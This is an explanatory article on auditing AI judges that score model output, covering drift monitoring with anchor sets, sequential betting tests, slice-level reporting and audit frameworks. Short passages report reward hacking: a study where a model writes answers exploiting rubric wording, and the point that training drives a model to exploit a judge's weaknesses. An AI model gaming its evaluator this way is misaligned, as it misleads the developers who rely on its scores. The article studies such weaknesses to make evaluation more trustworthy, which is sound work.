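Suppose an AI judge scores a support chatbot's answers from 1 to 10, and the monthly average falls from 7.8 to 7.2. The chatbot may be giving worse answers, the judge may have become stricter, or customers may be asking harder questions. A company that guesses wrong may roll back a good update or ignore a real fault.

The company can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the current judge rescores last month's answers and their average drops from 7.8 to 7.4. The change in the judge then accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6-point fall. If the current chatbot answers last month's questions and the current judge gives those answers an average of 7.3, the change in the chatbot accounts for another 0.1. The remaining 0.1 is due to harder questions. This assumes that the judge's change affects old and new answers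 about equally.

A team can check the judge routinely by rescoring the same set of answers, called an anchor set, each time. If the scores change by more than repeat noise can explain, the scoring policy has changed. This holds only if the questions, answers and any reference material stay exactly the same. The judge should also receive the anchors the same way it receives ordinary answers, under the current instructions and settings, because batching alone can change scores. The team should keep the anchors out of the judge's prompt examples and any training data.

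Detecting a change in the judge doesn't require human labels, because subtracting the same label from the old and new scores leaves their difference unchanged. The labels show whether the change brought the judge's scores closer to people's.

### Testing after every new score

When nothing has changed, a single significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm. If a team tests 20 separate batches of scores from an unchanged judge, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

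A dashboard that repeats the test after every new score runs hundreds of tests. Because these tests share much of their data, the risk of a false alarm rises more slowly than it would with separate batches, but it keeps rising. A team that reacts to the first significant result has a false-alarm rate far above 5%.

### A running product of bets

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a way to monitor anchors that keeps its error rate however often the team looks. After each anchor, the method measures the gap between the judge's score and the human label, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

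g = (judge − human + 1) / 2.

A gap of 0.5 means the judge and the human agree, and a lower gap means the judge scored below the human. The baseline g₀ is the average gap over all anchors at the start of monitoring.

The method then bets that the judge has become stricter. It starts with evidence of 1 and, after each anchor, multiplies it by

1 + λ(g₀ − g),

where λ is the size of the bet. A gap below the baseline increases the evidence and a gap above it reduces the evidence. A second running product, with the sign reversed, bets that the judge has become more lenient.

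If the judge hasn't changed, the gaps average g₀ and each factor averages 1, as in a fair game. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 coin and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 coins. If the chance were higher, the gambler could make money on average by quitting at 200. This result, Ville's inequality, covers the whole period of monitoring, so checking more often doesn't raise the risk of a false alarm. It holds only if the team fixes each bet before seeing the next score and keeps the bets small enough that the product of the factors can't become negative. Li's method sets each bet from the earlier gaps.

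With R rubrics and two directions, there are 2R running products. Setting the alarm threshold at 2R/α keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below α. For five rubrics and an α of 5%, the threshold is 10 / 0.05 = 200.

Suppose the judge becomes stricter and the gap falls from its baseline of 0.50 to 0.45. The judge is then scoring 0.10 lower on the 0–1 scale, or 0.4 points lower on a 0–4 scale. With a bet size of 1, each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1.05. The evidence reaches 11.5 after 50 anchors and 131.5 after 100, and it passes 200 after 109.

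Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, which delays the alarm. If they alternate between 0.25 and 0.65, the average is still 0.45, but each pair of anchors multiplies the evidence by only 1.25 × 0.85 = 1.0625. The alarm takes about 170 anchors to go off.

The guarantee also depends on an accurate baseline. Li treats the baseline as exact because the experiments replay stored scores. A live judge's scores vary when it scores the same item again, so a single pass over the anchors gives only an estimate. Over a long enough period, even a small error in that estimate could set off a false alarm. Scoring the anchors several times at the start reduces this risk.

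### Which alarm came first?

Li's method runs alongside a main monitor, which tracks scores on ordinary answers to detect drops. There, a cheap judge scores every answer and a stronger judge scores a sample of them. The anchors test the stronger judge.

If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "system". This can mean worse answers or harder questions, since the method doesn't distinguish between them. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the main one does, or within a set number of items afterwards (the guard window), the verdict is "judge". The window is there because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of ordinary answers, so the main monitor may raise an alarm before the anchors have produced enough evidence.

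In one of Li's simulated runs, the judge became stricter at item 300. The anchor alarm came at item 735 and the main alarm at item 1,098, so the verdict was "judge". If the anchor alarm had come more than one guard window after the main alarm, the verdict would have been "system", and the team would have looked for a fault in the system that did not exist.

A wider window makes that mistake less likely, but the team has to wait longer before it can attribute a fall to the system. The verdict is also "judge" when both have changed, so after an anchor alarm the team has to recalibrate the judge and check the system again.

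### Two datasets and two judge changes

Li used 1,498 chatbot answers from HelpSteer2, a public dataset with human ratings on five criteria, and 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts with ratings on four. The original judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each run covered 1,200 items, and any change took place at item 300. After every fifth item, the judge rescored one of 200 anchors. Li allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, so the threshold for five criteria was 100.

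One of the changes replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model that raised average scores by up to 0.07 on the 0–1 scale. The table compares Li's method with two others on the same anchor scores. The first runs a 5% significance test on the most recent scores after every anchor. The second is Page–Hinkley, a change detector from 1954, with its threshold set using runs in which nothing changed.

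| Method | False alarms: chatbot answers | False alarms: summaries | Model change detected: chatbot answers | Model change detected: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running product of bets | 3% | 3% | 97% | 83% |
| Repeated 5% test | 75% | 67% | 73% | 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 3% | 8% | 40% |

The repeated test raised an alarm in every run, but in 27% and 17% of runs the alarm came before the change, so those runs don't count as detections. Page–Hinkley is the fairer comparison because, unlike the repeated test, it controls false alarms, but it missed most of these small shifts.

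Elsewhere in the paper, Li reports that the method detected the model change in 60 of 60 runs on chatbot answers. The 97% in the table probably doesn't count two runs in which the alarm came too early. All 60 runs used the same stored scores from a single model change, so they don't show how often the method would detect other changes. Detection depended heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 items, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs.

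The main monitor reacts only to falling scores, so Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was more lenient, couldn't have set it off. Li ran a harder test of attribution with a new prompt that told Gemini 3.1 Pro to penalise every flaw and pick the lower score when in doubt. This lowered most average scores by 0.04 to 0.15 for chatbot answers and by 0.10 to 0.23 for summaries.

With a guard window of 300 items, the verdict was "judge" in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers, compared with 91 for a window of 50. It was "judge" in all 120 runs on summaries, where the shift was larger and the anchors reacted sooner. In half of the runs on each dataset, the answers had also become worse. Li counts "judge" as correct in those runs because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable, although the verdict doesn't show the decline in the answers.

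When only the answers became worse, the full setup identified the system as the cause in 41 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 56 of 60 on summaries. It wrongly identified the judge as the cause in 2 of 60 runs on each task. Most of the remaining runs raised no alarm.

### A fault in one topic

Li also tested whether the main monitor could detect a fault confined to one topic. Li simulated a fault that made creative-writing answers less helpful and left answers on the other five topics unchanged. The cheap judge overrated the worse answers, so only the stronger judge's scores could reveal the problem.

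A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the milder version of this fault, whether the stronger judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the items. A monitor that kept a separate running product for each topic missed it in almost every run at 10%, but detected it in about half the runs at 20% and nearly three-quarters at 30%. With a more severe fault and the stronger judge scoring 30% of the items, the pooled monitor detected the fault in 42% of runs and the per-topic monitor in 95%.

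The anchor monitor pools scores across topics, so it could miss a judge that became stricter only about computer code. Splitting the monitor by topic would leave fewer anchors for each and raise the alarm threshold. A team that expects such changes needs more anchors, particularly in the topics that matter most.

### A simpler paired test

Continuous monitoring is most useful for changes that nobody announces. When a team knows that it is switching versions, it can compare them directly. Sunkavalli tested this with the five version changes in essay scoring. Both versions score the same m essays, and the team takes the difference in score for each essay. The test statistic is

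t = average difference / (s / √m),

where s is the standard deviation of the differences.

With 20 essays, this test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points out of 1,000 between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, took about 100 essays to detect 99% of the time. Many teams would accept a lower detection rate, and by the usual sample-size formula, about 50 essays should detect that shift 80% of the time. The false-alarm rate was 4% to 6%, close to the intended 5%.

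These figures come from resampling essays that the judges had already scored, and each score was the average of three calls. A team that makes only one call per essay would get noisier score differences and need more essays.

Pairing works well because it compares each essay with itself. Li's method compares the gap on a randomly chosen anchor with the average gap over the whole set, so ordinary differences between anchors add noise. Subtracting the judge's earlier score for the same anchor, instead of the human label, would probably detect small changes sooner.

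Sunkavalli also tried monitoring the judge's agreement with human scores instead of the scores themselves. For the largest Claude Sonnet shift, weighted kappa, a measure of this agreement, detected the change 77% of the time with 20 essays and 93% with 50. Kappa also didn't show whether the judge had become stricter or more lenient, or by how much, which the team needs to know to correct the scores.

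The paired test is valid for one planned check. A team that repeats it monthly on an unchanged judge has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming independent results. A team that plans 12 checks in advance can use a significance level of 5% / 12, or about 0.4%, for each. Li's method is better suited to a dashboard that people watch continuously.

### What anchors can miss

An anchor set reveals only changes in the judge that affect the scores of the anchor answers. If the anchors are all short and the judge has become stricter with long answers, the anchors' scores may not change. Unrepresentative anchors can also exaggerate a change, as they did for Gemma.

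A new judge can change many individual scores while barely moving the average, because increases and decreases cancel out. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the original judge, the average score for the correctness of chatbot answers moved by less than 0.01, but only 70% of the individual scores stayed the same. Some of the other scores may have changed only because scores vary when the same answer is judged again. An upgrade can also change how answers rank without changing the average, so a team should look at each anchor's change as well as the average.

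Leaked anchors are harder to detect. If a new judge was trained on the anchors and their labels, it may score them as people did but score new answers differently than people would. Anchors from public datasets such as HelpSteer2 carry more of this risk than private ones. Sunkavalli tested for leaks by giving 11 judges the first 150 words of essays and asking them to continue. None reproduced enough of the text to suggest memorisation, but the test is weak because a model can learn from an essay without being able to recite it.

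In Li's experiments on chatbot answers, the alarm came a median of 498 items after the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash. At that rate, a service that scores 1,000 answers a day would wait about half a day for the alarm, and one that scores 50 a week would wait about ten weeks. A low-volume service can rescore its anchors on a fixed schedule instead.

Li estimates that the full setup costs 64% as much as having the stronger judge score every answer, or about 70% with the widest guard window. The anchors account for 20 percentage points of this. Using fewer anchors would save money but make wrong verdicts more likely. One test, with a larger artificial shift and a guard window of 50, used 50 anchors instead of 200 and rescored them less often. Only the judge had changed in its 60 runs on chatbot answers, but the verdict was "system" in 48 of them.

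Human standards can also change. If a company decides that support answers should now be brief, labels based on a preference for detail are out of date, and the judge can match them perfectly while scoring by the wrong standard. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time. At each update, the same version of the judge should score both the old and the new anchors, so that the team doesn't mistake a change in the anchors for a change in the judge.

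### An unchanged judge with different errors

Even if the anchors correctly show that the judge hasn't changed, its scores for a new system may be misleading. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, by a different Li (2026), tested this with 35 AI coding agents that tried to fix the same 250 software problems. Three unchanged judges, including GPT-6 Sol, decided whether each fix worked, and their verdicts were compared with the results of automated tests.

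The judges accepted more failed fixes from stronger agents than from weaker ones working on the same problems. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the judges' tendency to accept its failed fixes averaged 0.82. A stronger agent's mistakes may look more convincing. In one upgrade, the share of problems solved fell by 0.4 percentage points according to the tests, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The share rose by 8.0 points when GPT-5 mini judged the fixes and by 9.6 points when GPT-6 Sol did.

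Fixed anchors can't reveal this problem, because the new agent's output isn't among them. Correcting the new scores with error rates measured on the previous agent made matters worse, raising the average error in comparisons from 3.8 points to 19.5. The correction is

estimated success rate = (acceptance rate − f) / (h − f),

where h is the share of working fixes that the judge accepts and f is the share of failed fixes that it accepts. For GPT-5 mini, h was typically about 0.87 and f about 0.66. The correction therefore divides by 0.21, which makes any error from outdated rates nearly five times as large.

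*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* recommends checking a sample of current output from both versions against reference labels. Adding the judges' verdicts to 80 labelled problems narrowed the resulting interval by only 5%, so most of the precision came from the labels.

### Pinned versions and their withdrawal

A team can prevent automatic upgrades by pinning the judge, which means requesting a specific dated version instead of an alias. Pinning doesn't guarantee identical scoring, however. Zhang and Yang note that a pinned version on a provider's servers doesn't offer the certainty of fixed weights. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), even honest providers alter a model's output through undocumented settings and default instructions.

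Some providers may also substitute a cheaper model without telling customers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise test queries and send only those to the advertised model, which is a reason to mix anchors with ordinary requests. A partial substitution would be hard to detect from average scores. If a substitute scores 0.10 lower but handles a tenth of the requests, the average falls by only 0.01.

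Providers also retire pinned versions. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the Claude Sonnet 4.5 version dated September 29, 2025 as retired on November 30, 2026. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies. OpenAI will shut down its August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026. It says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the January 2027 shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead.

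Providers can shut down preview models even sooner. In the Google developer forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), a user pointed out that Google had announced on February 26 that it would shut down the older model on March 9, less than the two weeks' notice it promises. The replacement was the preview model that Li used as the original judge.

Providers can also withdraw settings. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026, and its newer models reject non-default values even when called through older versions. Teams can't run temperature-0 checks like Sunkavalli's on those models, so they have to average repeated calls.

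When a provider announces that it will retire a judge model, the team should compare the old and new versions on its anchors while both are still available. After that, the team can compare the new version only with the scores it kept from the old one.

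## What do averages hide, and what should an audit report?

Suppose a judge agrees with the reference labels 95% of the time on nine-tenths of the answers and 55% of the time on the rest. Its overall agreement is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55% = 91%. With only two possible verdicts, 55% is barely better than guessing, but nobody can see that from the 91%. If the weak tenth contains all the answers in one language, the judge is nearly useless for people who write in that language.

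Averages can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose a judge scores coding answers half a point too high and writing answers half a point too low. If the two are equally common, its average error is zero, but a chatbot used for coding will look a full point better than an equally good one used for writing. A ranking can also look certain when the verdicts behind it are uncertain. A judge's scores can correlate well with human scores even if the judge is consistently too harsh or too lenient. A low overall rate of cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) can hide a few documents with many cycles, and a monitor that pools scores across topics can miss a fault in one of them.

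### Agreement on requests for research misconduct

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether 16 chatbots refuse to help with research misconduct, such as inventing missing data. Each of the 270 scenarios has four versions that range from overt to covert, plus a harmless one. Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, decided whether each response was a refusal. Three people also labelled about 200 responses to each version.

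| Version | Agreement between judges | Kappa between judges | GPT-5.5's agreement with human majority | Kappa with human majority | All three people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 96.3% | 0.875 | 87.5% | 0.616 | 79.5% |
| Overt | 96.9% | 0.937 | 93.0% | 0.858 | 92.5% |
| Covert | 92.4% | 0.846 | 77.7% | 0.545 | 77.2% |
| Most covert | 96.7% | 0.919 | 96.5% | 0.910 | 94.0% |
| Harmless | 99.0% | 0.820 | 99.0% | 0.870 | 98.0% |
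| All | 96.3% | 0.942 | 90.8% | 0.857 | 88.3% |

The overall kappa between the judges, 0.942, is higher than the kappa for any single version. This is possible because kappa depends on how varied the verdicts are, so the overall value need not be an average of the others. The overall agreement of 0.963 and kappa of 0.942 imply a chance agreement of (0.963 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) = 0.36, which is too low for two verdicts that both judges use about equally often but fits four. The judges chose between "compliance" and "refusal" for the misconduct requests, and between "helpful compliance" and "false refusal" for the harmless ones. The type of request determined which pair applied, so using four labels raised kappa by including a distinction the judges never had to make. Merging the labels into "refused" and "did not refuse" gives a kappa of about 0.92.

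Kappa was lowest for the harmless version, although the judges disagreed on only 1% of responses, because there were hardly any refusals.

A more serious weakness is that GPT-5.5 matched the human majority only 77.7% of the time on covert requests. The benchmark's reported rate of chatbot refusals for these requests, 45.4%, could be wrong by about 22 points if every disagreement went in the same direction.

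Covertness may not be the cause, since agreement was high on the most covert requests and fairly low on the most overt ones. Meguimtsop and colleagues wrote the "most overt" and "covert" versions by hand, and these often ask for advice, such as how to write up a training run that stopped early. They then had a model turn these into the "overt" and "most covert" versions, which ask for a finished product, such as the missing row of a results table. Checking whether a response supplies the row is easier than deciding whether advice helps someone mislead readers. An auditor who combined the two overt versions into one group and the two covert versions into another would mix easy and hard cases in both.

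The study also found that the two judges' refusal rates for responses from Anthropic's models differed by only 0.10 percentage points, but the judges disagreed on 3.7% of all responses. Comparing refusal rates probably hides most of their disagreements, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out.

### Weak slices and narrow faults

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, tested a compressed Qwen 3.5 model on 485 pairs of answers. The model passed their overall threshold of 75% for choosing the better answer. But with the stricter of two prompts, it chose the better answer in only 58 (38%) of the 154 pairs that tested whether an answer follows precise instructions. The study counted ties as misses, so the model did not necessarily prefer the worse answer in the other 96. If every pair counted equally toward the overall score, the model must have chosen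 the better answer in at least 92% of the remaining 331 pairs.

Pooling can also make a narrow fault look general. When Usami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to compare two identical answers, it correctly declared a tie in all 40 trials with ordinary text but picked a winner in all 80 trials with blank text. The pooled error rate of 67% describes neither case. The 80 trials repeated two prompts at temperature 0, so they are closer to two observations than to 80.

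Errors can also be concentrated in a few lines of a rubric. Zhu's judge made 85 errors on checklists with 130 lines in total. If the errors had fallen at random, about 60 lines would have had at least one. Only 34 did, and five of those accounted for 25 of the errors. A team that knows which five lines these are can rewrite them, but the average error rate of 4.7% doesn't identify them.

### One criterion out of six

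In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had three judges score AI agents' explanations of 1,000 trading decisions. Weighted kappa for the overall scores averaged 0.717 across the three pairs of judges, well above the minimum of 0.4 that the researchers had set in advance for publishing a result.

Agreement on the six criteria ranged from 0.935, for whether the agent's actions were coherent, to 0.202, for whether it accounted for constraints such as its cash and borrowing limits. A report with only the overall figure would have seemed to support claims about all six criteria.

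Chang and colleagues then rewrote the constraint criterion so that the top score required explicit arithmetic. When GPT-5.5 rescored 120 explanations, the average fell by 0.42 points on the five-point scale, and Qwen3 235B replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the best of the four agents on this criterion. Under the original wording, agents had apparently earned points for mentioning constraints rather than checking them. Only one judge used the new wording, so the test does not show whether it improved agreement between judges.

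High agreement can also hide an error that all the judges share. The researchers added 50 explanations that were correct but brief and 50 that were wrong but long and confident. The judges gave the brief ones an average score of 1.54 and the long ones 1.44, compared with 4.35 for the agents' ordinary explanations. The researchers concluded that the judges heavily penalise explanations shorter than about 60 tokens. But length alone can't explain the low scores for the brief explanations, because 84% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's ordinary explanations were that short, compared with 3% of GPT-5.5's, and the two agents' average scores differed by only 0.009 points.

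### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers often generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one that a judge scores highest, which is called best-of-N selection. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the answer it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved.

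The correlation combines two abilities. One is telling prompts that got good answers from prompts that got poor ones, and the other is ranking the answers to the same prompt. Only the ranking helps to choose an answer. The two combine as

r = r_between × √(B_J B_R) + r_within × √((1 − B_J)(1 − B_R)),

where B_J and B_R are the shares of the variance in the judge's scores and the reference scores that lie between prompts. Here those shares were 0.74 and 0.81, and the correlation within prompts was 0.27. The last term is therefore 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from differences between prompts, so a judge with no ability to choose between answers could still have had a correlation of 0.41.

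Landesberg accepts that overall correlation may be suitable for comparing whole models. But if every model answers the same prompts, differences between prompts don't help rank them.

GPT-5 also gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the answers directly raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. However, 500 of them were easy because one answer was deliberately bad. The original task was hard because all four answers came from Llama models, and two came from the same model with the same instructions. A judge would probably do better with more varied answers.

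### Rankings that look certain

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares models' answers to 500 difficult questions with a baseline model's answers. Four judges, all now out of date, scored each comparison on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers tested how well the five scores predicted that verdict. On average, the scores left about 55% of the variance in the verdicts unexplained, with a range from 26% for GPT-4o-mini to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off.

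The paper interprets this as a failure to follow the rubric, but unexplained variance is not always error. The judges were prompted to consider how much each criterion mattered for the type of question. Suppose correctness alone decides half of the verdicts and style alone decides the other half. If the two scores are unrelated and equally variable, a formula with fixed weights will leave 50% of the variance unexplained, even though the judge followed its rule every time. With five such criteria, each deciding a fifth of the verdicts, it will leave 80% unexplained. Weights that vary by question type could therefore account for all of GPT-4o-mini's 26% unexplained variance, but probably not DeepSeek's 90%.

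This defence of the judges is weaker if scores on the criteria are strongly correlated. Feuer and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria. If single verdicts show the same pattern, changing weights would leave only 3.5% of the variance unexplained in the example with two criteria. Most of the unexplained variance in the judges' actual verdicts would then have to come from noise or from considerations outside the rubric.

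After the researchers converted the verdicts to Elo ratings, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the overall ratings. They argue that the conversion hides uncertainty by forcing the verdicts into a single ranking. Averaging alone could produce much the same result. If the models' true strengths have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and each verdict has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, noise makes up 92% of the variance in single verdicts but only 2% in averages over 500 questions. A benchmark can therefore be precise even when its single verdicts are noisy. But averaging doesn't remove errors that recur across questions, such as a preference for one style, and these can go unnoticed even when the fit is nearly perfect.

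An audit can show how much of a ranking to trust by giving the uncertainty for each position. In Chang and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with every judge and in all 1,000 random resamplings of the data. The other three agents' averages were within 0.03 points of one another and the judges disagreed about their order, so Chang and colleagues report a three-way tie behind the winner.

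### When two verdicts are both reasonable

Reference labels can also hide disagreement. If reasonable people differ, a majority label keeps one defensible standard and discards the other. It would have discarded the stricter reading of the regulation that the Thai bar examiner applied.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish forced-choice ratings, where raters must pick one option, from response-set ratings, where they mark every option they consider reasonable.

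Suppose people rate 100 comments as toxic or not, and consider both answers reasonable for 40 of them. When forced to choose, most people pick "not toxic" for those 40. Judge A also calls all 40 "not toxic", but gets 10 of the other 60 wrong. Judge B calls all 40 "toxic" and gets the other 60 right. A scores 90% and B scores 60% against the majority labels. If the audit uses response sets instead, accepting any answer people consider reasonable, A still scores 90% but B scores 100%.

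This can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings.

But ambiguity does not explain every disagreement. On the covert requests in *SciIntBench*, the three people were split on 22.8% of responses, and GPT-5.5 differed from the majority on 22.3%. If it sided with the minority on half of the split responses, it contradicted all three people on about 11% of responses.

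A team should therefore keep each person's rating as well as the majority label. It also has to decide how to handle ambiguous cases. If a filter is meant to block any comment that a third of readers would find toxic, the team needs the share of raters who chose "toxic", which a majority label doesn't preserve.

### Small slices and false alarms

Looking at many slices carries the opposite danger of finding weaknesses that aren't there. If a judge agrees with the labels on 85% of a slice with n cases, the margin of error is roughly

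1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / n).

With 50 cases, the margin of error on a measured figure of 85% is about 10 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be 75% or 95%. Halving that margin takes 200 cases.

The worst slice also tends to look worse than it is. If a judge's true agreement rate is 85% in every slice and an auditor checks 20 slices of 50 cases each, the lowest measured rate will average about 75%. As with repeated monitoring, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

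The simplest protection is to choose which slices to check before seeing the results, based on where there is reason to expect problems. An auditor can still explore the data afterwards, but should confirm any weakness found this way on new cases.

An auditor who plans many tests can divide the 5% among them, as with planned checks over time. With 20 tests, each gets a level of 0.25%. Holm's method protects equally well against false alarms but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

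Usami and colleagues used this method to test whether judges pick a winner between identical answers less than 5% of the time. None of their four combinations of judge and prompt picked a winner in any of its 102 trials. A judge with a true rate of 5% would have a 0.5% chance of never picking a winner in 102 trials (0.95¹⁰²). Multiplying by four to correct for the four tests gives 2.1%, still below the 5% significance level.

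A stricter test also misses more real problems. With 50 cases and a significance level of 0.25%, a slice has to fall about 15 points, rather than 10, below the expected 85% to count as weak.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also does not protect against errors specific to one judge. Chang and colleagues used Holm's method to test 36 differences between agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the only judge, 27 were significant, but the panel of three judges confirmed only 18 of those.

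Another way to handle small slices is to pull each estimate towards the overall average:

adjusted estimate = w × (slice result) + (1 − w) × (overall result),

with w = τ² / (τ² + s²). Here τ is the standard deviation of true agreement between slices, and s is the standard error of the slice's result. Suppose overall agreement is 85%, a slice of 50 cases has 70%, and τ and s are both 5 points. Then w is 0.5, and the adjusted estimate is 77.5%. With 500 cases in the slice, it would be about 71%, because the larger sample deserves more weight.

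This adjustment reduces the average error across slices, but it can make a weak slice look better than it is. If a failure in that slice could do serious harm, the auditor should also report the unadjusted figure and collect more labels.

### An audit, step by step

An audit can follow this order:

1. **State the intended use.** The use determines which errors matter. For best-of-N selection, for example, they are errors in ranking the answers to the same prompt.

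2. **List the conditions that could change.** These include the wording of the prompt, the order and length of the answers, their language, and the version of the judge. The team should also choose its slices at this stage.

3. **Cross the conditions.** The judge should score every case under every combination. For 200 pairs of answers, three wordings, both orders and two repeats make 2,400 calls. If the team tried a new wording only on long answers, it couldn't tell whether a change came from the wording or the length.

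4. **Collect reference labels.** Several people should rate at least some of the cases in every slice. The set should also include answers designed to fool the judge, such as fluent ones with a serious mistake.

5. **Set thresholds before seeing the results.** They should depend on the cost of each kind of error. Usami and colleagues call their limits of 5% and 75% working rules, and no source offers thresholds that suit every use. The team should also decide what it will do if the judge fails.

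6. **Report the results by slice.** The report should describe the whole scoring policy and give the number of cases, the errors in each direction and the margins of error.

The report should also include how often the judge failed to give a usable verdict. Zhu could not read the judge's output for 30 of 210 answers. Counting all 30 as wrong raises the error rate from 4.7% to an upper limit of 18.3%. Missing verdicts can also be more common in one slice than in another. In *SciIntBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 gave no valid verdict on 7.0% of responses to the most covert requests, compared with 3.1% for the most overt.

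### Four ways to structure an audit

Several groups have proposed formats for such audits. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, and the judge's development, final setup and evaluation. The questions include whether anyone should even measure the quality being judged, what harm wrong results could do, and whether the report breaks down its averages. The cards set no pass marks, so a team could answer all 45 questions and still have an unreliable judge.

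Usami and colleagues instead test whether a judge declares a tie between identical answers and whether it picks the better answer when there is one. Both tests are needed because a judge that always declares a tie would pass the first and fail the second. If the model, prompt template, rubric, settings or software changes, they treat the result as a new judge that needs its own audit.

The protocol of Norman and colleagues is the shortest. It asks a team to:

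- report kappa along with raw agreement;
- swap the order of the answers;
- repeat each call at least three times with caching turned off;
- use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers;
- check for position bias before calling a very consistent judge reliable.

A team could do all of this in a few days. But the protocol leaves out rewording, severity, groups of writers and changes over time, and results on public benchmarks may not apply to the team's own material.

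*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) audits the rubric and the judge together. It checks whether the rubric is well written, whether judges agree when using it, whether it helps them predict human preferences, and how easily a bad answer can get a high score. For the last check, one model writes answers that exploit the rubric's wording, the judge scores them, and another model checks whether the high-scoring ones violate the rubric's intent.

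None of that study's six sources of rubrics was best on every measure, and high agreement between judges did not mean a rubric was hard to exploit. Roy and colleagues then revised their own rubrics, for example by adding rules about what not to reward. The share of attempts that fooled the judge fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges hardly changed. This kind of test matters most for a judge used to reward a model in training, because training will lead the model to exploit the same weaknesses.

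| Source | Main strength | What the team must add |
|---|---|---|
| Chehbouni and colleagues | Purpose, criteria and possible harm | Tests and thresholds |
| Usami and colleagues | Tests on equal and unequal answers, with planned slices | Wording, severity and changes over time |
| Norman and colleagues | A short list of basic checks | Tests on its own material and in each slice |
| Roy and colleagues | Rubric quality and resistance to exploitation | Checks on groups and new versions |

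The four overlap less than they might seem to, so a team could plan an audit with the cards, run the short protocol as a minimum, and add the other tests where the use calls for them.

### The objection of cost

The calls to the judge are usually the cheap part of such an audit. If each of the 2,400 calls above uses 1,500 input tokens, they use 3.6 million in total. At the list prices that Norman and colleagues recorded in April 2026, those tokens would cost between $0.54 and $18. The output would cost extra, and more if the judge reasons at length.

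Human labels take far more time to collect. Labeling 200 pairs takes 50 hours if three people each spend five minutes on every pair. At that rate, ten slices of 200 pairs each would take 500 hours.

A team can save money by matching the audit to the decision. If a judge only helps developers find answers worth reading, a swap test and a small labelled sample may be enough. If it decides whether pupils pass, the team should focus its labelling on answers near the pass mark and on the groups most likely to be misjudged. If there are only a few hundred answers to score, having people score them all may be cheaper than auditing a judge.
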